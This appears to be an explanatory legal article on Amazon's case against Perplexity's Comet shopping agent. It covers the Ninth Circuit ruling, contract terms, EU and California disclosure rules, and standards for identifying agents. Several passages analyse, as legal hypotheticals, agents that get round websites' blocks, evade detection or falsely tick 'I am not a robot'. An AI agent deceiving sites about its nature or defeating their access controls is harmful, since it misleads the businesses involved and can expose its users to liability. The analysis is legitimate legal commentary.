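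Neither side's preferred precedent fitted the case well. Rijo (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussing it, that the company accessed Facebook, so the new panel didn't feel bound on that point. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users, but the panel thought Comet's assistant did more than that.

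The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that if Perplexity's access was illegal, its customers might be criminally liable for helping. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access.

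Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the judges considered too abstract to justify an injunction. Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the claimed security risks. The judges concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### After August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

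The case then continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how those servers work.

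That ruling was only a prediction, on limited evidence, that Amazon's hacking claims would probably fail. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. According to HaystackID, they also left the User-Agent dispute unresolved and didn't consider the CFAA's separate fraud provision, which Amazon hadn't raised on appeal. A disguise would be more relevant to a fraud claim, but that provision also requires unauthorised access, so Amazon would face the same difficulty.

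### Cloud agents and public pages

The ruling is much less helpful to cloud agents such as Muse, because the operator's computers do contact the shop. Cooley thinks such direct contact, or closer control by the developer, might count as access by the company. A site that had told Meta to stay out of customers' accounts could then rely on *Power Ventures*, though it would still have to prove its losses.

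WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. A developer that follows this advice will build local agents, which are the hardest for websites to detect. The ruling therefore gives companies a legal reason to choose this design, even though the judges weren't trying to decide whether agents should be visible.

It is also unclear how much help a developer can give before it becomes responsible. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman compares Perplexity with RMG, which Ticketmaster successfully sued in 2007. As Goldman understands the case, RMG supplied software to ticket brokers and relayed their requests through its own IP addresses. If only the customers who run the software count as visitors, it is hard to see why RMG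 lost, unless the relaying or some other legal theory made the difference.

Agents that read pages without logging in have a separate defence. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization", according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). An agent comparing fares on an airline's public pages is therefore unlikely to break the CFAA, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. Courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow either decision.

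### Blocking agents and getting round the blocks

Perplexity's victory doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in. Amazon can still block any agent it can detect, as it did with Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Muse seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

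An agent that bypasses a block may create new legal problems for its operator. WSGR Data Advisor mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted material, and trespass to chattels, or interfering with someone else's property. In California, a claim of trespass to a computer generally requires damage to the machine or interference with how it works. One customer's order is unlikely to cause either, but thousands of simultaneous sessions might.

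The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. An agent that stays within the limit normally complies with this law without identifying itself, but evading the limit can break the law even if the agent does identify itself.

### A duty written into the terms

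A website can ask for identification in its terms of use. The appeals court said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through private terms for its users. For American sites, such terms are currently the most practical way to create a duty to identify, which the anti-hacking law doesn't impose.

The later history of *hiQ* shows how much a contract can matter. hiQ won its argument about the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in an agreed judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

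A contract binds only those who agree to it. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use, so a customer who sends an undeclared agent may breach them. Perplexity may not be a party to them. To hold Perplexity responsible, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted the conditions or wrongfully induced customers to break them (tortious interference). Terms at the bottom of a public page are harder still to enforce, because American courts usually require some sign that a visitor had notice of them and agreed.

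Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says deal openly with restaurants and airlines. This reasonably describes good business practice, but it isn't evidence of a general legal duty for agents to identify themselves. An airline can have a contract with a travel agency but may know nothing about the agent that fills in its booking form.

Enforcing the terms against customers would be possible but unpleasant. HaystackID cites a warning by Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt that platforms could pursue people who use agents, as the recording industry once sued its own customers. A shop would probably rather close a customer's account than sue over a small purchase. Goldman worries that if every site could set enforceable conditions on access, people would risk legal trouble during ordinary browsing without realising it. But he also acknowledges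 that Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents.

Failing to identify an agent doesn't by itself cancel a purchase. Nearly every American state has a law that allows software to form a contract on someone's behalf, even if no person reviews the transaction, and these laws don't require the software to identify itself. But if the shop asks at checkout whether an agent is placing the order, a false answer is more serious than silence, because it could breach the terms and might support a misrepresentation claim if the shop relied on the answer and lost money.

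### The EU's duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its rules, but not from this duty.

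An agent that fills in an airline's booking form probably has no one to inform under this rule. The agent interacts directly with its user, who knows it is an AI, and with a server, which isn't a natural person. An employee might read the booking later, but that doesn't seem to count as interacting directly with the agent.

The answer changes if the agent holds a conversation. Suppose the flat-hunter's agent messages a landlord through the lettings site, the landlord asks about pets, and the agent replies. The landlord is dealing directly with an AI system. If the agent's provider designed it for such conversations, the provider must make sure the landlord knows he or she is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

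A note at the start of the message, such as "I'm an AI assistant", would tell the landlord that an agent is writing, though the lettings site may deliver the message without detecting this. A Web Bot Auth signature wouldn't inform the landlord unless the site passed the information on, because the landlord never sees the request's headers.

### California's law against deceptive bots

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies only when there is an intention to deceive. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while misleading them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

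The law defines "person" to include companies, so it might apply even when no human reads what the bot sends. But a traveller's agent that enters a real name, real dates and a valid card isn't deceiving the airline about the content of the booking. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". A customer's own account, used mostly by hand, doesn't fit that definition well.

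The two laws would probably apply to some common situations as follows. No court decision settles these examples.

| What the agent does | Must someone disclose it under Article 50? | Must someone disclose it under California's law? |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in a booking form truthfully | Probably not, because it interacts with a server | No, because it doesn't deceive anyone about the booking |
| Ticks "I am not a robot" before buying | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably not, because the lie gets it past a check and isn't a sales pitch |
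| Discusses a viewing with a landlord | Probably yes | Only if it poses as a person to deceive the landlord about the deal |
| Sells a bicycle from an automated account, posing as the owner and inventing its history | Probably yes, if a person is replying | Probably yes |

Some newer American laws were written to regulate the AI that businesses use with customers, not to protect businesses from customers' agents. Utah, for example, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks. Maine restricts businesses from using chatbots in ways that could make customers think they are talking to a human.

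### Official work on agent identity

The existing laws described above don't require every agent to carry an identifier, and a law that did would go well beyond their disclosure rules. In August, Ropes & Gray described growing interest in federal and state legislation that would address AI agents directly, and advised companies to watch for it.

Government standards work has begun, but it is voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they can access. The centre asks in the paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how to show that an agent has authority for an action, and how to link its actions back to a person.

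While websites face similar questions, NIST's paper concentrates on agents that organisations run on their own systems. A company can refuse to give its own software a password until the software has an approved identity, but an airline has no such control over a traveller's copy of Comet.

A voluntary standard can become compulsory for some agents. A government department could require it when buying software, and a shop could require it in a contract with an agent's operator. The IETF's Web Bot Auth could become binding in this way, but only for operators that agree to use it.
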